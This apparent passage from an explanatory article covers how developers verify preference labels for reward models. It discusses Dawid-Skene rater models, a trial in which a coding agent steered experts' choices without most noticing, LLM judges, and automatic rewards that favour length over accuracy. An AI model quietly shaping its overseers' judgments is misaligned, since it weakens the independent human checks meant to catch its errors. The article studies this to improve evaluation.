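| Analysis | 75.6% | 87.0% | 89.0% |
| Decisions | 75.0% | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Writing | 63.7% | 82.7% | 85.5% |

This Skywork model averages 92.8% on RM-Bench but 70.9% here. Language may explain part of the drop, because a sister model based on Qwen, a Chinese family of language models, scored 78.1%. Still, good results on general benchmarks don't guarantee good judgment in a specialised field. The legal key also has limits. People who independently rechecked 5% of the pairs agreed with one another only 79% of the time, or 84% excluding ties.

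A reward model's low benchmark score in a subject is a reason to test the raters in that subject on questions with verified answers, perhaps using the benchmark's pairs. The score alone doesn't show that the raters are at fault, because a reward model can learn badly from good labels.

### When there is no answer key

For questions without a verified answer, the usual substitute is to have two experts label each pair separately and bring in a third when they disagree. If each expert is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of pairs, and about 99% of the labels they agree on are right. If they also share the same mistaken belief about one pair in ten, agreement rises slightly to about 84% of pairs, but only 87% of those labels are right.

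Experts also change their minds. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) warn in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* against treating scientists' ratings of research ideas as a fixed gold standard. Asking experts to label a few items again would show how much this matters in a given field.

The Dawid-Skene model, which dates from the late 1970s, makes better use of several imperfect raters. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes it as follows. Each item has a hidden true label, and each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each label when each answer is true. Given the true label, raters' answers are independent:

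P(all answers | truth) = P(answer 1 | truth) × P(answer 2 | truth) × …

Software alternates between estimating the hidden labels and the raters' error rates. *DAiSEE* (2016) used a version of this method to label the emotional states of people in videos. In that version, the software starts with the most likely label for each item, calculates how often each rater departs from those labels, gives more weight to the more reliable raters, and repeats these steps until the estimates are good enough.

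This works because how often two raters agree depends on how accurate each one is. Suppose rater 1 agrees with each of two colleagues on 58% of pairs, and the colleagues agree with each other on 52%. If each rater is equally accurate whichever answer is true, write b = 2 × accuracy − 1. Then b₁b₂ = b₁b₃ = 0.16 and b₂b₃ = 0.04, which gives b₁² = 0.64. Rater 1 is therefore right 90% of the time, and each colleague 60%. When rater 1 picks A and both colleagues pick B, the odds favour A by 9/(1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, so the model selects A even though most raters picked B.

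But b₁² = 0.64 has a second solution, in which the accuracies are 10%, 40% and 40%, and it produces the same agreement. Using the model therefore requires assuming that raters are better than chance, as does the agreement-based weighting that Ai and colleagues tested. *Snorkel* (2017) gives a guarantee for models of this kind, but only if average accuracy is above one half.

Dawid-Skene can be much more accurate than majority voting when its assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 12 raters, two of them adversarial. With three raters per item, Dawid-Skene was right 88.2% of the time and majority voting 81.2%. With seven, the figures were 97.0% and 91.0%. When mediocre raters replaced the adversarial ones, Dawid-Skene's advantage with three raters per item fell to about three percentage points.

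*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) also assumes that a rater's answer depends on the item only through its true label. This means no question can be harder or more misleading than another, which is untrue of most subjects. Suppose five nutritionists label 100 pairs, and four of them share a myth that makes them wrong on 20 and right on the other 80, while the fifth is right on all 100. The model will probably treat the majority's answers on those 20 as correct, estimate the four's accuracy at about 100% and the fifth's at about 80%, and give the least weight to the only rater who labeled every pair correctly.

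### Experts who work with an AI agent

AI help can lead experts who never speak to each other to make the same errors. People usually assume that an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the important decisions (Anthropic, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, 2026). The accompanying paper, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tests that assumption in a randomised trial.

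In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), fifty analysts trained in causal inference used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to judge whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advisory programme. They had to make four analytical decisions, such as whether to measure yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost, and whether to count all members' farms or only those enrolled. Each decision had two defensible options. A coin flip secretly determined which one the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it.

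The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and not statistically significant (17 points, p = 0.069). However, the four earlier coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have predicted 61%.

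KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, adds that analysts who had already taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. It also lists the trial's limitations: it used one task with synthetic data, the agent had instructions to take a side, and the researchers registered their plan after the first 17 people had started. The analysts also knew the methods but not the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience.

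The 86% figure shows how an agent could corrupt a check that relies on agreement, though it is not an error rate, because both options were defensible. If several experts use agents with the same lean and each follows it 86% of the time, any two will agree on 76% of pairs (0.86² + 0.14²), even if they know nothing about the answer. Dawid-Skene would treat the agent's lean as the truth and estimate that each expert is 86% accurate. The trial varied the lean at random, but an ordinary agent's lean would not vary that way. According to KIberblick, an agent without an assigned side chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

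Banning AI could still be a mistake. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the same research, says 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 to 65 minutes. But an agent that prevents plain mistakes can still push every expert towards the same side of an open question.

Experience may not protect people from being misled by automated aids. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated aid. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who corrected an AI's labels were more accurate if they had a less favourable view of AI. Requiring them to supply a correction whenever they rejected a label raised accuracy only from 66% to 68%.

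If experts have AI help, the developer can have them record their own choice before they see the AI's. To measure how much experts defer to the AI, the developer can show them a correct suggestion on a random half of the verified pairs and a wrong one on the rest. About 120 labels in each half would be enough to detect a fall in expert accuracy from 85% to 70%.

An LLM judge needs a similar check before it replaces experts. In *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, judges from three model families all favoured analyses produced with a structured method, while four experts who didn't know the source were split. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes comparing the judge with at least three people on 50 to 100 items, to see whether the judge matches the group at least as well as a group member does, though a judge that shares the experts'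 mistakes would pass.

### Choosing a response

Comparing accuracy on the two kinds of pairs helps identify why raters make mistakes. If raters do well on matched pairs but badly when the false answer is more polished, they can recognise the truth but let style outweigh it. If their accuracy is near 50% on matched pairs too, they probably lack knowledge or time.

Expert raters supply missing knowledge if the field has a settled answer. *JudgmentBench* implies a cost of roughly $80 per judgment. At that rate, testing one domain with 194 expert labels would cost about $16,000, and labelling 10,000 training pairs would cost about $800,000.

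**Access to sources** may let cheaper raters do the same work. In the legal benchmark, a reference answer raised Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy from 86.9% to 91.8%, which removed more than a third of its mistakes. GPT-5.2 improved from 80.5% to 88.7%. References helped less reliably with legal writing, where two of the five judges tested did worse with them. These results are for LLM judges, but people also recognised wrong chatbot answers much better once researchers told them which answers were correct. Someone has to write each reference, but the same one can be used for every pair of answers to a prompt. Debate between AI advisers is an alternative when no reference exists, but it takes raters longer.

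**Rubrics** can help when raters know the truth but reward something else. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) had raters look at a reference answer, put correctness first, and consider length, fluency and formatting only to break a tie. They could also call a tie or reject both answers. The paper doesn't compare this with ordinary labelling, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Huang and colleagues used detailed legal rubrics, also without a comparison group. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers' rubric scores did worse than simple choices, so a short rule about correctness may be a better start than a long checklist.

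**Automatic checks** take few resources to run and work well for code with thorough tests, but they are harder to build for open-ended facts. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compared several automatic rewards for factual accuracy and found that their results conflicted with one another and with benchmarks. Some rewarded length, format or brevity instead of accuracy. One looked up Wikipedia pages by title, so it provided no useful information on prompts written as questions.

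Developers can also **reweight existing pairs** to reduce a preference for style, though this can't add knowledge that the labels lack. Wang and colleagues used this method to raise accuracy by 14.2 points on pairs where the wrong answer was more elaborate, but accuracy fell by 14.0 points where the right answer was more elaborate. The calculation took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors.

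The last option is to **leave the domain out of preference training**. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) describes a system that learns from preference pairs only for search tasks. For code, the system runs tests, and for mathematics, logic and science, it compares answers with known solutions. The paper shows that this division is practical, but does not show how much it contributes to the system's performance.

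Leaving a domain out adds little labelling work, but the model also loses whatever it would have learned from the labels about clarity and tone there. If the developer removes the labels about diet but keeps diet prompts in the reinforcement learning stage, the reward model will still score the answers, using whatever preference for confidence or length it learned from other subjects. The developer has to remove those prompts too, or give them a different reward, and then test whether answers about diet have changed anyway.
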